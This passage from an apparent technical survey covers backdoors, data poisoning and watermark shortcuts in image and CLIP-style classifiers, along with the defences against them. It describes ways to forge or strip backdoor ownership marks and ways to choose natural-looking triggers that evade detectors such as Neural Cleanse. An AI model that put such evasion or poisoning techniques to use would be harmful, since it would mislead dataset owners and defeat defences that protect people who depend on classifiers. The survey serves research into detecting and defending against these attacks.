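Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface, using 100 genuine English clips for each kind of watermark. It wrongly flagged 4 clips without a watermark, 13 with PerTh, 10 with SilentCipher, 7 with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech with the PerTh watermark.

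With so few clips, the smaller differences could be due to chance. It's also a bit odd that all four watermarks together produced only 8 false alarms, fewer than PerTh alone. But the PerTh result fits the controlled experiment, and the vendor's account of its data makes the explanation quite convincing.

This detector caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark. Müller and Debus think it had learned real signs of synthetic speech from its much larger training set and used the watermark as an additional cue. If so, a good detection rate on unmarked fakes doesn't rule out the shortcut. To test for it, a developer also has to add watermarks to genuine recordings and count how many the detector flags as fake.

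The repair works the same way as adding watermarks to pictures of every ImageNet class. Müller and Debus trained a detector on the original recordings plus a copy of every clip, genuine and fake, with the PerTh watermark added. On unmarked recordings, the equal error rate fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. After this training, adding PerTh to genuine speech changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

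This is a much fuller recovery than in the video study, but the test used the same watermark as the repair. Developers would probably have to add each new watermark to their training data as it came into use.

People can use watermarks to discredit real media even if a detector ignores the marks. *Reject and Report* warns that someone who can forge a valid watermark can add it to an authentic photo to make it look AI-generated. The official watermark checker would then misclassify the photo, even without relying on a shortcut.

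### Marks that show who used a dataset

Many public datasets allow research but not commercial use. If a company trains a product on one anyway, the dataset's owner can usually see only the network's answers, not its weights or training data. A backdoor planted in the dataset lets the owner check, because a network trained on it will respond to a trigger that only the owner is supposed to know.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, describe the procedure, which develops a test from *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020). Before releasing the dataset, the owner adds a patch or a faint overlay to 10% of the images and labels them all as the target class. To test a suspect network later, the owner takes $m$ images from other classes and compares the probability of the target class with and without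 the mark:

$$d_i = p_i^{\text{marked}} - p_i^{\text{plain}}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d - \tau}{s / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\tau$ is a safety margin, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2. This paired t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the mark raised the target class's probability by no more than the margin. The owner accuses the developer only if the p-value is below a limit such as 0.05.

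Suppose the mark raises the probability of "dog" by 0.6 on average across 100 images, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $t = (0.6 - 0.2)/(0.4/10) = 10$, and the p-value is less than one in a trillion. For a network trained on data without the mark, the average increase is about zero, so $t$ is negative and the p-value is close to 1.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and 200 ImageNet classes, the p-values for networks trained on the marked data ranged from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-181}$. The p-values for networks not trained on that data were all 1, even when the networks were trained on data with a different mark. The tiny p-values aren't reliable as exact probabilities, because they depend on the t-test's assumptions holding extremely far from the average, but the two groups are clearly distinct. The marks lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points.

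The backdoor doesn't even have to work very well. Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the test succeeds:

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W - \beta - \tau) > t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W(1-W)}$$

$W$ is the share of marked images that the network assigns to the target class, $\beta$ is an upper limit on the target class's probability for plain images, and $t_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that $t$ has to exceed. With 100 images, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 0.2$ and a p-value limit of 0.05, the network has to assign only about a third of the marked images to the target class.

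If the network returns only predicted labels, without probabilities, the owner needs a different test, which gives weaker evidence. With this test, the p-values for networks trained on the marked data were as high as 0.018, which is below 0.05 but much closer to it than the p-values from the probability-based test. *X-Mark* (2026) applies the probability-based version to medical images.

### Can an ownership mark be harmless?

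The main objection is that the owner has published a poisoned dataset. Everyone who trains on it gets a network with a working backdoor, including researchers who have permission. Anyone who discovers the mark can then make those networks predict the target class.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, propose a mark that has no target class. The dataset owner gives the marked images random labels, so a network trained on them learns to predict scattered classes when the mark is present. A second version keeps the correct labels and uses optimised changes to the images. In both versions, the owner tests whether the mark lowers the probability of the correct class.

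This limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't remove the danger. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care what the car mistakes it for. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that no mark of this kind can be truly harmless, because the test works only if the network makes mistakes on marked images.

Another method looks for correct answers instead of errors. The owner first trains a small network to transform images so that ordinary classifiers misclassify them, while the objects stay the same. The owner then makes faint changes to some of the training images, keeping the correct labels, so that a network trained on them also learns to recognise the transformed images. If a suspect network recognises transformed images that other networks misclassify, this is evidence that it was trained on the owner's data.

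The table shows the percentage of each method's test images that networks misclassify. The columns compare networks trained on the marked dataset with networks trained on an unmarked one, using figures derived from Guo and colleagues' measures of harm.

| Ownership mark | CIFAR-10, marked data | CIFAR-10, unmarked data | Tiny-ImageNet, marked data | Tiny-ImageNet, unmarked data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
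| Patch with a target class | 100 | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 85 | 9 | 84 | 40 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 89 | 9 | 81 | 40 |
| Domain watermark | 10 | 87 | 42 | 94 |

The untargeted marks are only slightly less harmful than the patch by this measure, but the measure doesn't account for their being harder to steer. The domain watermark makes the network better at recognising the watermark's test images. Its evidence is weaker on the harder dataset, with a p-value of $10^{-6}$ on Tiny-ImageNet compared with $10^{-54}$ on CIFAR-10, but both are well below the usual significance thresholds.

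### Disputing the evidence

A small p-value shows that a network responds to the mark. To win a dispute, the owner also has to show that the mark came first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, describe how an accused developer could challenge this:

1. Find the marked images in the public dataset, using a detector of unusual high-frequency patterns.
2. Train a clean network on the remaining images.
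3. Train a small generator to produce a new mark that looks different from the owner's but has the same effect on the accused network, and no such effect on the clean one.
4. Run the owner's test with the new mark and present the result as a rival claim.

Li and colleagues experimented with six kinds of ownership mark and found that forged marks did at least as well in the ownership test as the originals. They also proved that a test based only on a network's outputs can't distinguish two marks that have the same effect on the network.

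The forgery shows that someone can make a convincing mark after the network exists, but it doesn't prove innocence, because it doesn't explain why the accused network responds to the owner's mark. A dishonest owner might also try to forge a mark to accuse a developer who never used the dataset, though that would be harder if the network had no backdoor to imitate. Li and colleagues recommend cryptographic timestamps, which would let an owner prove that the mark existed before the dispute. They say owners seldom use them because of the cost and complexity.

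The detector used in the first step of the forgery found the marked images with over 99% accuracy for most of the six methods. A developer could also run it before training, delete those images, and perhaps never fail the test. For the same reason, any good defence against poisoned data could also remove an ownership mark.

### Marks that make pictures useless for training

An ownership mark leaves the dataset usable for training. Someone who doesn't want anyone to train on their pictures can try to make them "unlearnable", so that people can still see what the pictures show but a network learns little of use from them.

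Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, add a different mark to the training images of each class. If all the airplanes have one mark and all the dogs another, a network can fit the training labels perfectly without learning to recognise airplanes or dogs. Unlike a backdoor attacker, the data's owner wants the network to do badly on ordinary pictures, which don't have the marks.

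One of their marks is a handwritten number. CIFAR-10's airplane class has the number 0, so every airplane gets a handwritten zero, chosen at random from MNIST. ImageNet's classes need up to three digits. If $M$ is 1 where the digits are and 0 elsewhere, the marked picture is

$$x' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel. Outside the digits, only the last term remains and the picture doesn't change. Inside them, the result is a mixture of white and the original. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 becomes $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. At $\alpha = 0$ the mark is invisible, and at $\alpha = 1$ it completely covers what is behind it.

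The second kind of mark sets a few pixel values to maximum brightness, always in the same places for a given class. The third brightens and darkens overlapping squares in a fixed pattern for each class.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the original pictures reached just over 70% accuracy on unmarked test pictures. Training with digits at $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced this to below 40%. The bright pixels had a similar effect, although they changed only about 22 of each picture's 3,072 values. On ImageNet, accuracy was below 30% with either mark, compared with more than 50% with the original pictures in the same set-up. One network classified up to 90% of its marked ImageNet training pictures correctly, but it had learned little about the objects in them.

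These results show that the marks disrupt training, but not that they prevent it. An accuracy of 30% or 40% is far above chance on either dataset. The baseline was also weak, since well-trained networks exceed 93% on CIFAR-10. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited computing power and may not have tuned the training enough. A more determined developer might train a more accurate network on the marked pictures.

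The researchers tested two countermeasures, random noise and heavy alteration of the training pictures, such as cropping. Neither defeated the bright pixels, but heavy alteration undid the brightness pattern at its original strength and allowed the network to learn normally. The researchers suggest a stronger pattern, which is also easier for people to see.

Many of the backdoor defences described earlier would not help the developer much, because they look for a small group of unusual images and here every image has a mark. Adding random digits to all the images might weaken the rule, but each image would still have its original mark.

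A pretrained network is probably a bigger threat to this kind of protection. The class names on Zaigrajew and colleagues' training pictures were also class-specific marks, and the classifier built on DINOv2 apparently relied little on them. Handwritten digits might also fail against that classifier, though marks designed for DINOv2 could work better.

The owner also needs to control nearly all the pictures of a class. Evtimov and colleagues marked the entire training set, but a person who posts photos online can mark only their own. If a developer also trains on unmarked photos of the same kinds of objects, the network can learn the objects from those. The method may suit face recognition better, because each person is a separate class and could mark most of the photos in it, but old photos and pictures taken by friends would still be unmarked.

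## Whether a planted trigger differs from a natural feature

Classifiers learn a planted red square and a carton factory's watermark in the same way, because each predicts a label and so lowers the loss. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about what clean data look like, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that was already in the data. If they are right, no defence can detect backdoors in general, and every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker might be able to violate.

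### The argument step by step

1. Finding tampered data requires some knowledge of untampered data. Robust statistics, the field that SPECTRE draws on, usually assumes that the clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve.
2. Nobody has a description like that for photographs.
3. A trigger can be something that ordinary photographs contain, and the pictures that contain it can have correct labels.
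4. Some features already work as triggers although nobody planted them.
5. A method without assumptions therefore has no reason to flag the planted features and leave the others alone.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet's training set and kept the label "cat" to show that a trigger can look ordinary. Classifiers trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so it isn't obvious that a defence should flag them.

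A tennis ball can act as a trigger that nobody planted. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier predict that class. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures has also made classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

The tennis ball and the antlers are weaker examples than the hats, which have nothing to do with whether a picture shows a cat. A picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are part of a deer, so the classifier is using features it was supposed to learn, though its answer may be wrong.

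Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task, which can't be determined from the pictures alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with land birds and water birds. The background is a shortcut for a classifier meant to recognise the bird, but the relevant feature for one meant to recognise the habitat.

Two identical datasets could both contain cats in hats, one because an attacker added them and the other because some cat owners like hats. Any program that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. This argument is hard to dispute, but it only covers datasets that are identical. Khaddaj and colleagues' pasted hats were only "somewhat realistic", and a program that looks for signs of photo editing might well find them. The researchers suggest that careful editing or an image generator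 could make the hats more convincing. Their experiments illustrate the argument but don't prove that every trigger can be hidden this way.

They also list the assumptions behind existing defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a hat may not be. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), a defence from 2021, assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve a network's performance on clean ones. Levine and Feizi's voting method assumes that the useful natural features appear in more images than the attacker can poison.

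### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search for natural triggers in 56 downloaded models, 40 of them image classifiers. The researchers used optimisation to look for a single change that makes a model misclassify many inputs, while a person would still classify them correctly. They found 315 such changes. Three existing backdoor scanners, including Neural Cleanse, found at most 65.

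A trigger patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made an ordinary ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the validation images to one class. On 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best patches had an average attack success rate of 88.31%, but the best warps reached only 31.50%. Planted warps work much better than that, so not every kind of trigger has a natural counterpart.

The total of 315 depends on a broad definition, which includes a kind of trigger that mixes the picture with one from another class. This trigger worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10, but a person might also be unsure how to classify the mixed picture.

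Triggers designed on three of the classifiers also worked on others trained on the same data, mostly with success rates above 70%. This suggests that the training data are an important reason the triggers work. But the triggers were produced by optimisation, so unlike the carton watermark, they needn't match any visible mark in the training pictures.

Natural triggers also make it harder to interpret a scanner's alarms. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes false alarms on clean classifiers of handwritten digits, which occurred because small changes can turn most digits into an 8. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), a detector tested on ten clean and ten backdoored networks flagged half of the clean ones at the chosen threshold. The researchers take this as a sign that the detector can find accidental backdoors, but it could also just be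 producing too many false alarms.

### The strongest feature

Since a defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "has cat ears" or "has a red square". A feature is strong if adding one more training picture that has it greatly changes how the network handles other pictures that have it.

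To measure this, they use the margin, which is the score of a picture's given label minus the highest score of any other class. For a horse with a red square and the label "dog", a high margin means that the backdoor works. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on pictures with the feature when the network trains on a random part of the dataset that contains exactly $k$ other pictures with the feature. The strength is

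$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Suppose the average margin on marked pictures rises from −8 with no red squares in the training set to 7 with 500. Each marked training picture adds 0.03 to the margin on average. A feature like "sky" has a strength close to zero, because training on one more picture with sky barely changes the margin.

A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some value of $k$, since $g$ must rise from a low value to a high one. But Khaddaj and colleagues also need the trigger to be stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of pictures. They measure this at only one value of $k$, usually where the network trains on half of the trigger pictures.

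In one of the researchers' own tests, 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and each network trained on half of the data, which included about 1,250 marked pictures. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that more examples made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. When each network trained on 30% of the data instead, the trigger stood out again. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know.

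### Finding pictures that reinforce each other

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method looks for groups of pictures that help the network with one another. It relies on an approximation called a datamodel, which treats the margin on picture $z$ as a sum of contributions from the training pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

$S'$ is the part of the dataset used for training, $f$ is the margin, and $w_{z,i}$ is how much picture $i$ raises the margin on picture $z$. If $\Phi$ is the set of $p$ pictures with some feature, out of $n$ in total, the feature's strength is approximately

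$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i}\right)$$

In other words, it is the average help that a picture in the group gets from another member, minus the average help it gets from outsiders. The defence then works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 small networks on random parts of the dataset, and estimate all the contributions.
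2. Pick a random group of pictures. Swap members for outsiders as long as a swap makes the group stronger.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures.
4. Give each picture a score based on how often it ends up in the final groups, with small groups counting more.
5. Delete the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and train a new network.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the strongest possible group is exactly the set of poisoned pictures if the trigger is stronger than other features by a wide enough margin and the datamodel is accurate. Finding that group exactly is too slow in practice, and the faster swapping procedure doesn't have the same guarantee.

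The defence was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Adversarial" means that the attacker first made the pictures harder to recognise, as in the label-consistent attack.

| Attack | Images poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.94 | 73.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
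| False labels, first trigger | 5% | 96.38 | 95.40 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.49 | 10.44 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| False labels, second trigger | 5% | 99.21 | 95.85 | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| Correct labels, adversarial | 1.5% | 15.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Correct labels, adversarial | 5% | 58.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Correct labels, plain | 5% | 26.09 | 9.17 | 9.90 | 3.56 |
| Correct labels, plain | 10% | 50.62 | 24.72 | 26.07 | 3.42 |

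The new defence kept the attack success rate at or below 4%, but ISPL did slightly better against the first six attacks. The new assumption helped only against plain clean-label attacks, where the poisoned pictures are ordinary members of their class with a mark added. Those pictures probably do help a network recognise clean ones, so ISPL's assumption fails.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each attack, even though CIFAR-10 is tiny. Repeating this on ImageNet would take far more computing time.

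### What happens to a strong feature that belongs there

Khaddaj and colleagues' defence would probably delete some of the most useful pictures in the dataset. Their example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, because a few more pictures of the breed quickly make the network better at recognising it. The defence cannot distinguish these pictures from a few horse pictures that contain a trigger and are labelled "dog".

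The defence also deletes 10% of the data whether or not there is an attack. When the attacker poisons 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 pictures, the defence removes 5,000, so at least 4,250 of them are clean. The small loss in average accuracy doesn't show which clean pictures were removed. If they came mainly from rare subgroups, the network could become much worse at those subgroups while its overall accuracy barely changed. The experiments didn't measure this.

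Khaddaj and colleagues criticise Levine and Feizi's assumption because many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few pictures. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to a defence that deletes small groups of pictures with a strong effect.

One argument for flagging only the strongest feature is that any feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there is no reason to flag the weaker one. This makes sense if the goal is to remove anything an attacker could use, but less sense for a developer who wants the classifier to recognise rare dogs. That developer could use the scores to choose which pictures to inspect, and delete only the ones that look wrong.

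### The birthday cake in CC3M

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report what may be an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a web dataset of captioned pictures. They designed a detector for poisoned pictures in the training data of CLIP-style models and also ran it on data they hadn't poisoned.

The detector compares pictures in random batches of 2,048. For each picture $q$, it measures the distance $d(q)$ to the 16th nearest neighbour in the model's representations, and compares it with the same distance for each of those 16 neighbours:

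$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{o} \left(\frac{d(q)}{d(o)}\right)^{m_o}$$

The exponent $m_o$ estimates how many dimensions the data have around neighbour $o$. If a picture's distance is twice that of its neighbours and the exponent is 3, the score is 8. Poisoned pictures cluster tightly, but they are so rare that a batch seldom contains more than a few. Their 16th nearest neighbour is therefore usually a distant, unrelated picture.

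Huang and colleagues looked through the CC3M pictures with the highest scores. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the 2.3 million pictures the researchers could still download. In their experiments, a planted patch worked on every test image when it was in only 0.01% of the data.

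To test whether the cake acted as a trigger, the researchers used a method based on Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images for their own model. A second pattern worked on 98.92% for a publicly available OpenCLIP model.

A search like this might find a strong trigger for any caption. Two searches run as a check, using a caption about a great white shark, found patterns that worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of the images. But the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. Starting from a picture of a shark would have made the comparison fairer.

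There are two other reasons for caution. If someone pastes a cake onto a picture of a hen, a caption about a cake is partly right. And the OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, another collection of captioned web pictures, so the explanation works for that model only if similar cake pictures are common there too. The evidence makes an accidental backdoor plausible, especially in the researchers' own model, but not certain.

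Nobody had planted the cake picture, but the detector flagged it because it was a rare picture repeated with the same caption. A simple attack looks the same, so the detector could not distinguish the two.

### Who added the mark, and who can use it

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* groups triggers with accidental marks. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as water birds appearing on water. Others come from data collection. If only the water birds in a dataset have a photographer's signature, the signature is a cue of this second kind, and so is a trigger that an attacker adds. The survey then separates accidental cues from deliberate ones, and divides the deliberate ones into harmful cues and harmless cues, such as watermarks that identify an owner.

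The table compares a planted trigger with the carton watermark and with a provenance watermark in the training data of a detector of AI-generated media.

| | Planted trigger | Carton watermark | Provenance watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who added it? | An attacker, secretly | Probably factories or sellers | An AI company, usually openly |
| Are the labels correct? | Not in dirty-label attacks, but yes in clean-label ones | Yes | Yes, the marked media really are AI-generated |
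| How often does it occur in training? | From under 0.1% of images to 10% or more in experiments | In many carton images, but no one has published a count | In anything from none to all of the fakes |
| Does it appear by chance in use? | Hardly ever for an artificial pattern, but often for an ordinary object | Yes, on other web photos with Chinese text | Yes, on new output from the same company |
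| Who can exploit it? | The attacker, and anyone who discovers the trigger | Anyone who can add text to a picture | Anyone who can add or remove the mark |

Neither correct labels nor frequency distinguishes a planted trigger from a watermark or a natural feature. Clean-label attacks also use correctly labeled images. The watermark in ImageNet's carton images is rarer than most experimental triggers, because cartons make up only about 0.1% of the training images.

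The clearest difference is whether the mark turns up by chance. An attacker can choose a pattern that almost never occurs in ordinary pictures, so the backdoor causes no mistakes until someone uses it. The carton watermark causes mistakes in normal use, so the developer may notice it. This difference mostly disappears if the trigger is a hat, because hats are common in ordinary pictures.

### The website as a common cause

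The causal graph that represents a backdoor attack as a confounder can also describe the watermark if the source website replaces the attacker. A carton factory puts its name on the photos on its website, most of which show cartons, so the website influences both the watermark and the object in the picture.

The one difference in the graph is that in a dirty-label attack, the attacker writes the label directly, whatever the picture shows. The website only influences what is in the picture, and the correct label then comes from a person or a caption.

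Adjusting for the website has the same problem as adjusting for the attack. Suppose a seller's website supplies 200 pictures, 150 of cartons and 50 of brooms, all with its watermark. Other websites supply 99,800 pictures without watermarks, of which 100 show cartons. A picture with the watermark has a 75% chance of showing a carton, compared with 0.1% for the others. To find out whether the watermark itself matters, a developer would have to compare marked and unmarked pictures from the same website, but no website supplies both.

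But a developer dealing with a watermark is in a better position than one facing a secret trigger. Web datasets often list each picture's web address, so the confounder may be known. Once the developer has seen the watermark, they can also add it to pictures of every class, as Li and colleagues did, which they couldn't do with a trigger they hadn't found.

The website graph fits the carton watermark reasonably well, but it doesn't cover every shortcut. A seller might add a watermark because the photo shows a product for sale. The object then causes the watermark directly, much as a clean-label attacker uses an image's class to decide whether to mark it. The classifier can learn this shortcut without a confounder.

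### What defenders know from elsewhere

Defenders usually have information that isn't in the dataset. They know what a carton is, and that Chinese characters aren't part of one. They may know where the pictures came from, or have a few images they trust. They can also use a vision-language model to check whether a label fits a picture.

This limits what follows from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it, since they only say that detection is impossible without assumptions. A defender can tell the two identical datasets of cats in hats apart after learning that one of them came from a stranger who added 500 pictures last week.

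Some methods also separate planted triggers from natural features fairly well in practice. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a method that finds the smallest set of internal features separating two groups of pictures, then uses that set to judge whether a suspected trigger is just a natural difference between classes. The method reached the top results in two rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored networks, and came second in another. The planted triggers in those rounds were therefore often recognisable, though an attacker might still have been able to choose a more natural one.

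Outside knowledge has limits too. The people Zeng and colleagues hired to check images knew what a dog looks like, but they missed most of the poisoned images that had correct labels.

### Intent and secrecy

Whether someone planted a feature deliberately doesn't affect the training loss, but it matters for security. An attacker chooses the target class and when to use the trigger, and can change the trigger once a defence becomes known. The watermarks in carton images don't change in response to defences such as ABL. A remedy for natural shortcuts can therefore be useful even if an adaptive attacker could easily break it, while a backdoor defence with the same weakness offers much less protection.

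The right response also depends on how the mark got there. A developer who finds a planted trigger has reason to distrust everything else from the same source, while one who finds a factory's watermark only needs to correct the data or retrain the network.

It may not matter to someone harmed by a wrong prediction how the model acquired the rule behind it. An attacker with a copy of a clean model and a few pictures can search for a natural trigger without touching the training data. They have less control than an attacker who plants a trigger, because they can only work with classes that happen to be vulnerable. But inspecting the training data for tampering wouldn't stop them.

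### Using each field's tools on the other's problem

If triggers and shortcuts are similar, a tool made for one should often help with the other. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations, and suggests that future work try methods developed for each problem on the other.

Ideas about shortcuts have already been useful in defences against backdoors, such as CBD. In another defence, by Zhu and colleagues, a small branch learns the trigger in place of the main network. Against a patch on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy rose from 73.14% to 75.53%. They also designed an attack to stop the branch from learning the trigger, but the branch still learned it early in training, and the ASR was 0.01%.

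In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed text classifiers' training examples that contained simple features unusually closely tied to one label. This gave near-perfect protection against attacks that insert words. In their data, triggers were easy to tell apart from harmless features because they were much more closely tied to their labels. An attacker could presumably narrow that difference by choosing a trigger word that already appears more often with the target label.

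Backdoor defences have done worse against natural-looking triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for photos that happened to contain a second object, such as jeans or a chain-link fence. They gave those photos a false label, so the second object became the trigger without any editing. Networks trained on the Open Images photos gave the false label to 68% of pictures with the trigger.

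Activation clustering found only 9.7% of the poisoned pictures, and Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the networks. Spectral signatures found 65% of the poisoned pictures, but deleting the flagged ones and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, so the defences didn't fail for lack of poisoned examples. The trigger looked natural, but the rule was still planted because the poisoned pictures had false labels.

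*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* comes closer to testing natural features, since nobody had tampered with the data. The researchers found that activation clustering couldn't detect pictures with natural triggers, and that three methods for repairing backdoored networks hardly removed the triggers. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network on newly generated patch triggers worked better, reducing the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowering accuracy by two percentage points.

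The carton watermark would be a good test case. A developer could train a network on ImageNet with a defence such as ABL or CBD and measure on ImageNet-W how much the network still relies on the watermark. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences on datasets including ImageNet-1K, but only against planted triggers.

Defences that look for wrong labels would probably keep the watermarked cartons, because they are labelled correctly. Checking predictions with a vision-language model, as PRISM does, seems more promising. If a classifier labels a watermarked hen as a carton, the second model should reject that label, unless it has learned the same shortcut. The CLIP models that Li and colleagues tested seemed to make that mistake very rarely, so they might catch many of the errors the watermark causes.
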